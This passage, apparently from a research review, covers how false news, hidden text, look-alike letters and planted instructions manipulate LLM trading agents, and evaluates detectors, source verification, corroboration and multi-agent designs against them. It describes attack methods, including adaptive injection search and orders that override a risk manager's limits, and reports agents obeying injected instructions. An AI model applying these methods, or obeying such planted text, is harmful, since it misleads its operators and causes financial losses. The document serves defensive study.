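For a group of N agents, they estimate a total cost of about N × $10, plus a further effect that grows faster than N when the orders arrive close together. The model shows why the further effect could matter more. If the agents all buy at once, each one also pays for the price rise that the others cause:

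| Agents buying together | Total order | Price move | Extra cost per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16,000 | 0.16% | $13 |
| 5 | $80,000 | 0.8% | $64 |
| 25 | $400,000 | 4% | $320 |

The total extra cost rises with the square of the number of agents, from $13 for one to $8,000 for 25. These figures apply only to a thinly traded stock. The proportional rule also becomes unreliable for very large orders. If λ were a thousand times smaller, as it might be for a large company's stock, moving the price by 4% would take 25,000 agents.

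The manipulator profits by selling into this demand, which requires shares, a brokerage account and good timing. Wang and Saxena's attacker has none of these and can only post. Wang and Saxena therefore treat the agents' orders as an opportunity for a richer manipulator, but they do not estimate how many agents would make the manipulation worthwhile.

### Would agents really act together?

Human traders usually disagree about news, which gives sellers someone to sell to. Wang and Saxena argue that trading agents could remove much of this disagreement, because thousands of them may read the same feeds through a few similar models. One false post could then lead many agents to place orders in the same direction within seconds. They also expect that trend-following programs could join in, that the price jump could trigger stop-loss orders, and that a burst of trading near the close could distort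 the closing price that funds use to value their holdings.

All of that is projected, not measured. In the experiments, the same false headlines often changed the decisions of models from three different companies, but the models ran separately, and none of their orders affected a price that another model saw.

The same researchers' September 2026 review of trading agents suggests that agents vary more than the argument assumes. Of the three newer models they tested, one almost always ignored the 2013 Associated Press hoax, while the other two nearly always sold. The operator's prompt also affected how often agents reacted. Agents hold different shares, run at different times and, in some cases, wait for a customer's approval. Traders who realise that agents are buying on a false report may sell to them, which would limit the price rise but leave the agents with the losses.

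With the tariff headline, however, people took a rising price as confirmation of a rumour. Wang and Saxena's agent has a similar weakness because it is prompted to trade in the direction of the trend. If some agents bought on false news, the higher price could make the news look more convincing to agents that later check it against market data.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. By June 2026, US lawmakers had begun to press the SEC on how it would supervise AI-driven trading, according to Wang and Saxena.

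The estimate still lacks the number of agents that read the same text and can trade on it at about the same time. Robinhood has 150,000 agent accounts. If one in a hundred reacted to a post with a $16,000 order each, they would trade $24 million of stock. With the smaller λ used above for a large company, that would move the price by about 0.24%. In a thinly traded stock, the orders would exceed the available offers.

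### Estimating the loss for a particular system

An operator can get a more useful figure than the published averages by combining its own order sizes with price moves from past hoaxes. For each false report that changed the agent's decision in testing, it should record the order and then calculate:

- loss on a purchase = shares bought × (price paid − price at exit) + trading costs

The purchase price should include the rise that the report might cause, and the exit price should reflect the correction. The operator can try several rises, such as 1%, 7% and 50%, and several delays before the agent sells. The operator should run each case with and without the agent's stop-loss, and report the typical and worst losses.

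An operator with one small account can usually ignore its effect on the price of a large stock. A broker or software provider cannot assume its effect is small, because it may supply the same feed and default prompt to thousands of customers. It should add up the orders that all their agents would place on the same false report, and compare the total with the stock's normal trading volume over the few minutes before a correction is likely. Only the provider can do this calculation, because outsiders don't know how many agents share the feed.

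## Screening text and verifying its source

Once operators have estimated the losses a false report could cause, they can decide how much delay to accept, and how many true reports to lose, in order to stop it. The first step, which takes the least work, is to clean each text so that the model and any human reviewer read the same words. Detectors then look for rewording, planted instructions and false claims. Checking the source takes longest, but it can stop a well-written false report that the earlier steps missed.

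### Removing what a reader cannot see

The system should store every text exactly as it arrived, because cleaning destroys evidence. For a web page, it should then compare the displayed text with the extracted text, as in the earlier test, and remove from the extracted text any words a reader cannot see.

Rizvani and colleagues warn that innerText, a standard browser function for extracting visible text, drops text that the code marks as not displayed but keeps text of zero size. Some of the dropped text will be harmless, since many sites hide menus or labels meant for screen readers.

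Operators cannot rely on their scraping software for this screening. Rizvani and colleagues tested mid-2025 versions of four scraping libraries. Scrapy, BeautifulSoup and Cheerio kept hidden text by default, while newspaper3k removed some of it. None of the four converted look-alike letters. The researchers also found no filter for either technique in the trading platforms QuantConnect, OpenBB and Backtrader, and warned their maintainers in September 2025.

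A firm that buys headlines from a vendor cannot see how the vendor cleans them, so Rizvani and colleagues want vendors to publish their cleaning rules and keep both the raw code and the displayed version of each headline.

### Finding letters from other alphabets

Programmers often clean text with NFKC, a conversion defined in the Unicode character standard. It replaces variants of a character, such as the wide Latin letters used in East Asian text, with the ordinary form. It does not change Cyrillic "а" because that is a separate letter, not a variant of Latin "a". It also leaves many invisible characters in place, so programmers have to remove those separately.

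To find homoglyphs, a program needs a table of characters that look alike, which Unicode publishes with its Technical Standard 39. The program uses the table to convert each string into a "skeleton", in which look-alike characters become the same character. If a word in a headline has the same skeleton as "Nvidia" but different character codes, someone may have altered it.

The skeleton is only for comparison, because the table also turns the digit 1 into the letter "l" and 0 into "O". A model given the skeleton would get "lO%" instead of "10%". The system should use the match to correct the company's name and leave the rest of the headline unchanged.

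A simpler test looks for words that mix alphabets. It catches "Nvidia" with one Cyrillic letter, but misses Exxon Mobil's ticker, XOM, if all three letters are replaced with Cyrillic lookalikes, because the word then uses only one alphabet. Comparing each word's alphabet with the rest of the headline catches this case too. Genuine headlines sometimes contain Greek symbols or foreign names, so the test should flag headlines with mixed alphabets rather than delete them.

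Rizvani and colleagues built a clean-up module that turns Cyrillic look-alikes back into Latin letters. It takes less than 0.1 seconds per headline and stopped all of their look-alike attacks. That is a weak test, because the module reverses the same substitution table the researchers used to create the attacks. They acknowledge that it misses other substitutions, such as a vertical bar for a lowercase "l". Replacing every bar with an "l" would damage real headlines, including one they found that used a bar to separate "J.P. Morgan" from "Software".

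### Detectors for reworded text

Cleaning leaves ordinary words alone, so it cannot reveal adversarial rewording. Detectors for rewording exploit a side effect of the search that produced it, which often leaves a text close to the boundary between two labels or heavily dependent on one unusual word. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, tested three:

- WDR removes one word at a time and records how the classifier's output changes. A second model judges from the pattern whether someone altered the text.
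- FGWS swaps rare words for common synonyms and flags the text if the probability of its original label drops by more than 0.05.
- UAPAD adds a disturbance that tends to change labels, and flags the text if its label changes.

Half of the test texts contained synonyms chosen to fool the classifier. The detectors correctly judged whether a text had been altered for 89% to 94% of news texts, but only 56% to 84% of film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. The classifiers were small, older models, and they sorted the news by topic, not sentiment. Financial headlines are short and full of rare terms, so an operator should not expect the accuracy seen on the news texts.

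Rusert then added words to genuine texts so that the classifier still gave the right label but the detector raised an alarm. Detection accuracy fell by an average of 39 percentage points for WDR, 62 for FGWS and 39 for UAPAD. Rusert counts these alarms as errors, although the texts had been altered. An attacker could use this method to make a trading firm block accurate news or to overwhelm its reviewers with alarms. A check of the classifier's own confidence, which needs no retraining, brought detection accuracy back to as much as 80%.

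### Detectors for planted instructions

Most detectors that screen an agent's input for planted instructions are small models that score each text before the agent reads it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 detectors on three benchmarks. The table shows the share of planted instructions that five of them caught when Liu set each one to flag 1% of clean texts.

| Detector | Emails, tables and code answers | Office, travel and banking records | Shop records |
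|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (2025) | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (Meta, 2025) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor (2026) | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron (2026) | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard leads in the first column because its public training data included 1,116 texts from that benchmark, though not the attacks used in the test. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu placed in the shop records, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the records containing those attacks and 55.8% of the records containing the other nine. Training on the kind of document being screened therefore mattered more than training on the attack's wording. None of the three benchmarks consists of market news, so an operator has to test detectors on its own feed.

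False alarms also depend on the kind of document. At its default setting, ProtectAI v2, a widely available detector, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of clean records from the office, travel and banking tests. If every alarm stopped the agent's task, 69.1% of tasks would have failed. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a plain confirmation that a password had been updated. Cleaning text before screening it can also reduce false alarms. When Liu stripped the formatting code from software documentation, PIGuard's false alarm rate fell from 24.6% to 5.6%.

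If a trading agent reads 20 texts before each decision and the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean texts, about 18% of decisions will include at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Dropping the flagged text and continuing with the rest is usually better than cancelling the decision.

### Training on altered examples

Developers can improve a detector by training it on attacks, but it may learn to recognise an unrelated difference between attacked and clean pages. For example, if the attacked pages come mostly from shops and the clean ones from newspapers, the detector can learn to recognise shops. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by pairing each attacked page with a copy that lacked only the planted instruction. Most of its 38,675 pairs use instructions found on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026.

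They trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, to minimise:

- loss = average labelling error on the two pages + λ × penalty
- penalty = log(1 + e^(m − attacked page's score + clean page's score))

The penalty shrinks as the attacked page's score rises above that of its clean version. In the formula, m is the target gap between the two scores and λ is the penalty's weight. The table compares the trained model with large models that received only a prompt. The catch rates follow from the published accuracy figures, since half of the test pages contained an attack.

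| Detector, on pages in HTML | Attacks caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |

BrowseSafe-Guard also costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models. But its training pages came from the same process as its test pages, and Liu's results suggest that its lead over those models may not carry over to a financial feed. Even within the benchmark, its false-positive rate rose to 7.4% when the same pages were supplied as Markdown, a simpler text format.

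A capable trading agent still needs a separate detector, because a model can evidently obey an attack during a task that it can identify when asked. In 74% of the cases where Chen and colleagues' models followed a planted instruction during a task, the same model had recognised the attack in a separate detection test.

Results from the published attacks also understate what a persistent attacker can do. The instructions from real websites succeeded against seven agents on 0.5% to 4% of tasks when repeated unchanged. Success rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 95% against Kimi K2 when the instructions were revised in response to the agent's behavior over up to 64 attempts. An outsider would rarely get such detailed feedback from a private trading agent, but an operator can run the same kind of search on a private copy.

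Paired training could also make a sentiment model more robust. Each original headline would be paired with one headline that has the same meaning and another that has the opposite meaning. The model would be trained to give the first the same score as the original and the second the opposite score. This would address both oversensitivity to wording and insensitivity to meaning. The operator would still have to test the model on rewordings found by a different search, because the model might learn only patterns specific to the program that wrote its training examples.

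### Detectors for false financial news

Blocking machine-written text instead of false text would remove true reports that a model drafted, and the detectors are unreliable on short texts. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports that Fast-DetectGPT's catch rate fell from 72% to 32% when texts shrank to 50 words, at a setting meant to flag 1% of human writing. Another detector, RADAR, flagged 61% of human-written texts of that length. A third, Binoculars, stayed stable, but most headlines are far shorter than 50 words.

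Results seem to conflict on how well language models can detect false financial claims from the text alone. *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task* (2026) describes retrained models that won a competition on this task, with 95.4% accuracy on the public test and 96.3% on the private one. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, found that language models did much better when they could compare an altered paragraph with the original. Without it, their answers were unstable and often invalid.

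Retraining probably explains much of the difference. A model trained on many false claims from one collection can learn the writing habits of the people who compiled it, just as PIGuard learned its benchmark's documents. A high score then shows that the model can recognise that collection's false claims, but not that it can recognise a new lie by someone who writes like a financial journalist.

### Why a text-only filter cannot catch a good fake

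The headline "Chief executive arrested overnight" can be true of one company on Monday and false of another on Tuesday, but a filter that works only from the words has to classify both the same way. Wang and Saxena conclude more generally that, where true and false reports look alike, a filter can catch more false ones only by blocking a similar share of true ones.

The limit depends on how many fakes give themselves away. Suppose a share s of false reports contain a flaw that no true report has, and the rest read exactly like true reports. Then:

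- highest possible catch rate = s + (1 − s) × false-positive rate

If 40% of crafted texts contain a detectable flaw (s = 40%) and the operator accepts a false-positive rate of 5%, even a filter that finds every flaw catches only 40% + 60% × 5% = 43% of crafted texts. Better software can't raise this limit, because the other 60% have no flaw to find and the filter flags them only as often as it flags genuine text.

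Text filters can still catch careless forgeries, planted instructions and hidden text. A language model may also recognize that a text names the wrong chief executive or repeats a famous hoax, but this relies on knowledge from outside the text, which may be out of date. A filter can also learn which kinds of claim are false more often and send all of them, such as every report of an arrest, for a slower check, without deciding which ones are true.

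Wang and Saxena limit their claim to filters that examine one item at a time before anyone verifies it. A system that also uses the source, other reports or market data has more information for judging each item.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a system receives 10,000 items, of which five are false. A filter catches 90% of the false items and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones:

- false items caught = 0.9 × 5 = 4.5
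- true items flagged = 0.05 × 9,995 = about 500
- share of alarms that are correct = 4.5 ÷ 504.5 = 0.9%

A reviewer who spent two minutes on each alarm would need about 17 hours to find four or five false reports. Catching all five would hardly help. The false-positive rate matters far more:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Correct alarms, as a share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.9% |
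| 1% | 100 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 31% |

Accuracy is misleading here because a filter that flagged nothing would classify 99.95% of these items correctly. If the competition winner had the same 3.7% error rate on true and false items, it would raise about 370 false alarms.

To build their benchmark, Chen and colleagues started with about 1.1 million web pages picked out by a classifier already in use with a browser agent or by a search for suspicious phrases. Three large models then voted on whether each page contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent, and only 5.3% of the pages passed.

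### Comparing defences at the same false-positive rate

Almost any detector can catch more attacks if its operator lowers the alarm threshold, so a catch rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught about 74% of the planted instructions in the office, travel and banking records, but it also flagged 20% of clean records. Horizon-Labs caught 82% while flagging only 1% of clean records. At a threshold where PIGuard also flagged 1% of clean records, it caught 2.1% of the planted instructions.

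Other researchers share this view. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) argues that a single overall score hides the harm from false alarms, and *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses one threshold, set for a low false-positive rate, on every dataset. For trading agents, Wang and Saxena recommend reporting the remaining attack success rate at a given false-positive rate on genuine news, along with the full curve across thresholds.

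An operator should choose the threshold on one sample of its own feed and measure the results on a later one. Liu used the same texts for both, which overstates the detectors' performance. The sample also has to be large, since a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce only one false alarm on average in 1,000 clean items.

Evaluators should measure a filter's false-positive rate on breaking news separately. If 50 of 10,000 legitimate items are reports of dramatic events, a filter could block all 50, the very news a trading agent is meant to use, and still have an overall false-positive rate of only 0.5%.

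### Checking where a report came from

Each way of checking a source answers a narrower question than whether the report is true.

| Check | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the filing in the regulator's database | The company filed this text | False statements by the company; news it has not filed yet |
| Verify the feed's digital signature | Nobody changed the item after the sender signed it | Anything false or altered before signing |
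| Check the account's age, identity and links from the organisation's website | The account belongs to the named person or organisation | A hijacked account |
| Find a second source that did its own reporting | Someone else reached the same conclusion | An error or lie that misled both |

An official filing is strong evidence of who made a statement, but it is often slow. A US company usually has four business days to report a chief executive's departure, so a missing filing does not disprove a same-day report. Wang and Saxena suggest that agents could act only on claims the issuer has signed, but they note that this would also exclude genuine early reports, which are unsigned.

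The sender signs an item by combining its exact characters with a secret key. The customer checks the result with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one letter. Wang and Saxena note that a signature establishes where an item came from but not whether it is true. Signing therefore lets the customer detect changes made by an intruder on the connection to the vendor, but not changes a dishonest editor makes to the headline before it is signed.

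Account checks have the same weakness. In their 2026 review of trading agents, Wang and Saxena replayed four real hoaxes that had first appeared through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service. They conclude that all four would probably have passed a check of the source's label. Comparing an organisation's separate channels gives some protection against hijacked accounts. When intruders used the SEC's X account in 2024, for example, a denial appeared on the chair's account 15 minutes later.

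All these checks depend on knowing where each item came from. The system should record each item's feed, arrival time and original characters, along with any source the item cites. Ren and colleagues show why this helps with their invented headline about an Nvidia upgrade. A reviewer who knows which feed supposedly supplied the headline can see that it never appeared there. A system can check this before it trades by requesting the item again directly from the publisher.

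### Ten copies of one report

Corroboration helps only if the second source could have disagreed with the first. Suppose a dramatic claim from an unknown account has a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. A news outlet that does its own reporting would confirm it 60% of the time if it is true and 2% of the time if it is false:

- value of one independent confirmation = 0.60 ÷ 0.02 = 30
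- odds after one confirmation = 30 to 9, or a 77% chance of being true
- odds after two = 900 to 9, or 99%

Ten copies of a report count as one source, because an outlet that repeats whatever it reads is as likely to publish a false claim as a true one. Each copy multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1, so ten copies leave a 10% chance at 10%.

The system should count a claim's original sources instead of the outlets that repeat it. It can group items that share wording, link to the same page or cite one another, and treat an item that gives no source as a possible copy. Under this rule, CNBC and the Reuters story that cited it would have counted as one source in the tariff-pause case. The system should not count a source named in a text until it has independently found that source's report, because an attacker can invent the source.

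In their review, Wang and Saxena also tested corroboration in a simulated market with about the depth of a thinly traded stock. The simulated agents copied decisions the researchers had measured in three language models. When 400 agents received a fake report of an SEC investigation, their sales pushed the price down by an average of almost 10% at its lowest point. When the agents acted only on reports that a second source had confirmed, the price fell 0.1%, the same as with no agents.

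That success depends on the assumption that no second source repeats the fake. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, as it might if another outlet copied the story, the price still fell by at least 5% in 88% of runs. A check that protects most customers may therefore not prevent a fall in the market price.

### What published trading agents check

None of the 15 academic papers in that review describes a trading system that uses either provenance or corroboration. Seven schemes received no credit for protecting their information sources, and eight received partial credit. Six of those eight received it for combining signals through voting, ranking, debate or a learned policy, and the other two for using curated or simulated inputs.

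Voting and debate can reduce noise, but if every participant reads the same false report, their agreement adds no evidence about whether it is true.

The ratings are based on published papers, and a working system may check more than its paper describes. Wang and Saxena also examined the code of the seven schemes that had released it. This raised two of them, FinMem and FinAgent, from no credit to partial credit on this measure, but none reached full credit. A separate assessment by a language model disagreed with the researchers on 53% of ratings across all their measures, so the line between no credit and partial credit is uncertain. The finding that no scheme earned full credit is probably more reliable, because it depends on whether a paper describes two specific controls. The review did not cover brokers' commercial agents.

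### What waiting costs

Corroboration takes time, and other traders may act first. Let p be the chance that a report of a certain kind is false, G the gain from trading at once on a true one, L the loss from trading on a false one, and d the share of the gain that disappears during the wait. If the wait exposes every false report, waiting is better when:

- p × L > (1 − p) × G × d

| Case, with G = 5% | Loss on a false report | Gain lost by waiting | Waiting is better if |
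|---|---|---|---|
| Fast trader, moderate loss | 5% | 40% | More than 29% of such reports are false |
| Fast trader, Emulex-sized loss | 50% | 40% | More than 4% are false |
| Slow investor, moderate loss | 5% | 2% | More than 2% are false |

These inputs are invented, but they show why different traders need different rules. A fast trader might reasonably act at once on a signed feed that is almost never wrong but wait for confirmation of an anonymous post. A long-term investor loses little by waiting in both cases. A trader whose whole gain disappears in the first second can't wait and still profit from the news, so the practical choice is to restrict the feed to sources that are rarely wrong.

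Waiting alone is not verification. The headline that set off the Emulex crash came 43 minutes after the fake release but only repeated it.

The trade-off between speed and checking matters little for many language-model agents because they are already slow. Wang and Saxena measured a median of more than 240 seconds per decision for TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, in its fastest configuration. An agent that takes four minutes to decide can look for a second source during that time, then check the result just before it sends the order. Wang and Saxena put the response time of conventional trading algorithms at less than 0.1 seconds, and even Rizvani and colleagues' clean-up module could take up most of that time.

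## Cross-checking with several models, agents and kinds of data

An agent that takes minutes to decide has time to consult another model, another agent or a table of prices. This cross-check helps only to the extent that it and the model it is checking fail on different texts.

### When a majority vote helps

Suppose three models each misjudge 10% of texts and the system follows the majority. If their errors are independent:

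- chance that the majority is wrong = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If all three misjudge the same texts, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, gives a formula for the cases in between. If each model is right with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 if independent, 1 if identical), then:

- chance that the majority is right = p × (p + ρ(1 − p)) × (3 − 2p + ρ(2p − 1)) ÷ (1 + ρ)

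| Correlation between errors | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority wrong, if each model is wrong 10% of the time | 2.8% | 6.2% | 8.8% | 9.8% | 10% |

A correlation of 0.2 between models removes nearly half of the benefit of using several, and adding more models doesn't restore it. A variance formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that N models with correlation ρ are equivalent to N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. With a correlation of 0.4, nine models are equivalent to 2.1 independent votes, and no number of models is equivalent to more than 2.5.

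A majority vote among models also works only if the models are usually right. When Wang and Saxena blended false news into the feed, four models from three makers changed their decisions 46% to 72% of the time. If such news misleads each of three models 60% of the time, independently of the others, it misleads the majority 65% of the time.

### Do models from different makers fail together?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%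 of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Using models from different makers helps only a little. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.46 between models from different makers and 0.53 between models from the same maker on a mixed set of questions. On a harder set, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.40. At the correlations measured between different makers, any number of models would provide at most two to three independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar limit, with nine models from seven families equivalent to 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes.

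Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every model is wrong at once. All 67 models in Chen's largest test missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, when the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Voting can't correct an error that every model makes, so testers should record how many false reports fool all of their models. If 6 of 40 do, no vote among those models can stop more than 85% of the 40.

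None of those tests used market news, though Zhang's did involve trading. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made daily calls on 24 large US stocks from February to November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock on the same day, they unanimously recommended buying over 95% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. The majority call was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors had been independent.

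That correlation reflects a shared habit of recommending purchases more than a shared misreading of the news. Three models that always recommend buying will be right and wrong together, whatever they have read. Zhang also counts only buy and sell calls, which excludes any day on which a model recommended holding. DeepSeek recommended selling in 27.5% of its calls, but hardly any of those are among the 189 cases in which all three models recommended either buying or selling. Treating "hold" as a disagreement would probably lower the correlation.

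The hoaxes in Wang and Saxena's September review are closer to the problem a defender faces. The table's figures are based on the rates at which GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold after each false item, and on the assumption that separate runs are independent.

| False item | Majority sells | All three sell |
|---|---|---|
| Invented SEC investigation | 100% | 77% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% |
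| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | about 95% | under 4% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | about 89% | under 4% |
| Fake Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | about 24% | 0% |

Requiring all three models to agree would have stopped most sales on three of the five items, because Luna almost never sold on them. The same rule would also block sales on true reports whenever Luna didn't sell. Wang and Saxena also cite a simulated market in which more capable models acted more alike, so requiring agreement may offer less protection as models improve.

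### Disagreement as an alarm

A system can hold a text for review whenever its models disagree, instead of following the majority. This works better with different kinds of software than with several copies of one model. *TriAgent* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored 4,838 sentences from Financial PhraseBank with a general word list, FinBERT and versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model. For any two of the three, both were wrong on only 13% to 15% of the sentences that at least one got wrong.

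They also prompted three copies of a small Qwen model to act as an optimist, a pessimist and a neutral analyst. The copies agreed 81% of the time, and their vote had an F1 score (an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect) of 0.66, slightly below the 0.69 the model scored alone.

The three tools tended to disagree more when the language model was wrong. In pairs of one wrong and one right answer from the model, the disagreement was larger for the wrong answer 90% of the time. The model was right on 96.5% of sentences when all three tools roughly agreed, but on only 28% when it contradicted the other two. FinBERT is probably a better check here than it would be on new headlines, because its developers trained it on PhraseBank.

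When methods disagree, the one in the minority is sometimes right. The word list and FinBERT both scored a sentence saying that "net profit halved" as positive, while Qwen correctly scored it as negative. A majority vote would have kept the error, but an alarm triggered by disagreement would have sent the sentence to a reviewer.

Disagreement between models is most useful for detecting text that exploits one model's weakness. In Rizvani and colleagues' test with look-alike letters, o3 still mapped 88.4% of the altered headlines correctly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro mapped 12.1%, so the two would have disagreed on at least three-quarters of the headlines. Comparing tools doesn't help detect a false report of an arrest, because they all correctly classify it as bad news.

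### Chains, aggregators and debates

Designers can also give agents different jobs. Wang and Saxena tested four arrangements on eight stocks, with GPT-4o-mini and the same trading rules in each:

- **Single agent:** one model reads everything and decides.
- **Chain:** a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which reports to a trader.
- **Separate analysts:** three analysts, for fundamentals, technical indicators and sentiment, report to an aggregator, which briefs the trader.
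- **Debate:** three analysts form their own views and discuss them for two rounds, and the trader reads the whole record.

| Attack success rate | Single agent | Chain | Separate analysts | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concrete false event | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Vague claim about the market's mood | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| One-sided selection of evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| Invented indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
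| One conclusion credited to several sources | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| **Average** | **75%** | **28%** | **9%** | **74%** |

None of the multi-agent arrangements removed the false claim, which appeared in the output of at least one intermediate agent in every run. In the chain and the separate-analyst design, however, the trader received a cautious summary that presented the claim alongside other evidence. In the debate, the trader saw three analysts apparently agree on the claim after discussing it, although all three had read it in the same feed.

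This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the debate let the analysts talk to each other and also lacked the aggregator used in the separate-analyst design. A debate that ended with an aggregator might do much better. For the concrete false event, a chain with a single news analyst reduced the success rate as much as three analysts did, which suggests that the summary matters more than the number of analysts.

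A system that rarely trades would also look safe when compared with the single agent's normal decisions, so Wang and Saxena compared each arrangement's decisions under attack with its own decisions without one. The rates became 31% for the chain, 10% for separate analysts and 84% for the debate.

They did not test whether the separate-analyst design still acts on true breaking news. The false-positive rate they report, about 0%, comes from runs on an ordinary feed.

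### One-sided posts about Apple

In the September 2026 study *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua and colleagues corrupted only one of three sources, social media. Analysts for social media, news and fundamentals, all running on GPT-4o-mini, reported to a coordinator that forecast the return. A risk controller and an executor then turned the forecast into trades. The researchers tested five levels of attack, with the attacker's posts making up from 15% to 75% of those the social media analyst read.

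One attacker wrote favourable or unfavourable posts at random, and the other wrote only strongly negative ones. The random posts did no harm, and the return was 0.9 to 2.3 percentage points higher with them than without. For the negative posts, the researchers also tested a single agent and three other designs:

- **Two coordinators:** both read all the analysts' reports and exchange views.
- **Bull and bear:** one coordinator looks only for reasons to buy and another only for reasons to sell, and a third combines their views.
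- **Pairs:** three coordinators each compare a different pair of sources, and a fourth gives less weight to the outlier.

The table shows the change in return, in percentage points, averaged over five runs. The last column shows results from the same test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

| Share of negative posts | 15% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% | Qwen, range over all shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
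| Single agent | -5.2 | -5.6 | -5.7 | -6.2 | -5.4 | -5.2 to -4.5 |
| One coordinator | -0.6 | -3.2 | -3.6 | -4.3 | -4.4 | -6.1 to -1.5 |
| Two coordinators | -0.3 | -1.4 | -2.2 | -2.4 | -1.4 | -2.1 to -1.5 |
| Bull and bear | -0.5 | -0.6 | -0.1 | -0.6 | -1.3 | -0.9 to +0.4 |
| Pairs | +0.1 | -0.6 | -1.1 | -1.0 | -0.8 | -0.8 to +0.2 |

The last three designs lost less than a single coordinator at almost every share with both models. With Qwen, the single coordinator lost more than the single agent at shares of 60% and 75%.

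The bull-and-bear design's small losses are hard to explain, because with GPT-4o-mini the negative posts moved its final forecast about as far as they moved the single coordinator's. The small losses may have been luck. The evidence for the pairs design is more coherent, since its final forecast moved less. One of its coordinators, presumably the one that compared news with fundamentals and never saw the posts, barely changed its forecast.

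These results all cover one stock, Apple, in one month, November 2021. Its share price rose about 10% that month, so anything that made the agents sell was likely to cost them money. In a falling month, the same posts could have raised their returns. Sua and colleagues argue that more stocks and months would mainly reduce uncertainty, but that is hard to accept for returns. GPT-4o-mini's training data also extends past 2021, so it may have included information about how Apple's shares performed.

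The Sharpe ratio, or return per unit of risk, sometimes rose under attack. With GPT-4o-mini and negative posts, it rose at every share in the bull-and-bear and pairs designs, by up to 5.5. It also rose when the researchers attacked TradingAgents, although the return fell by about two points. They explain that TradingAgents traded more cautiously, which reduced volatility. Dividing by a smaller volatility can raise the ratio.

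That does not explain every case. In the bull-and-bear design at 15%, the average return fell and volatility rose, but the average Sharpe ratio still increased by 1.9. Sharpe ratios calculated from a single month of daily returns are unstable, and annualising them multiplies every fluctuation by about 16, so the change in return is easier to interpret.

### Votes when honest analysts disagree

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, released in August 2026, examined both the role that an attacker reaches and the arrangement of the agents. With GPT-4.1, corrupted news or posts given to an analyst succeeded on 19% to 30% of days. The other three attacks needed access to an agent's prompt or input:

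| Role | Manipulation | Made to sell | Made to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Argues persuasively for the attacker's choice | 42% | 53% |
| Trader | Pursues the opposite objective | 18% | 14% |
| Risk manager | Receives an order that overrides its limits | 96% | 99% |

The risk manager also made the final decision, so no later agent could correct it. The attacks differ too much in method and access to show which role is weakest in general. Success rates are also a poor guide to financial losses. Attacks on the risk manager changed 97% of decisions, but cost a $100,000 portfolio only $43 per attempt on average. The typical changed decision cost nothing because the portfolio's position stayed the same.

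The study then attacked one of three analysts in four arrangements. The table shows success rates with GPT-4.1.

| Arrangement | False news: sell | Planted instructions: sell | False news: buy | Planted instructions: buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts vote | 1% | 2% | 44% | 51% |
| Analysts revise after reading each other's reports | 2% | 4% | 14% | 28% |
| Chain | 5% | 11% | 42% | 45% |
| One decision agent reads all the reports | 6% | 21% | 24% | 33% |

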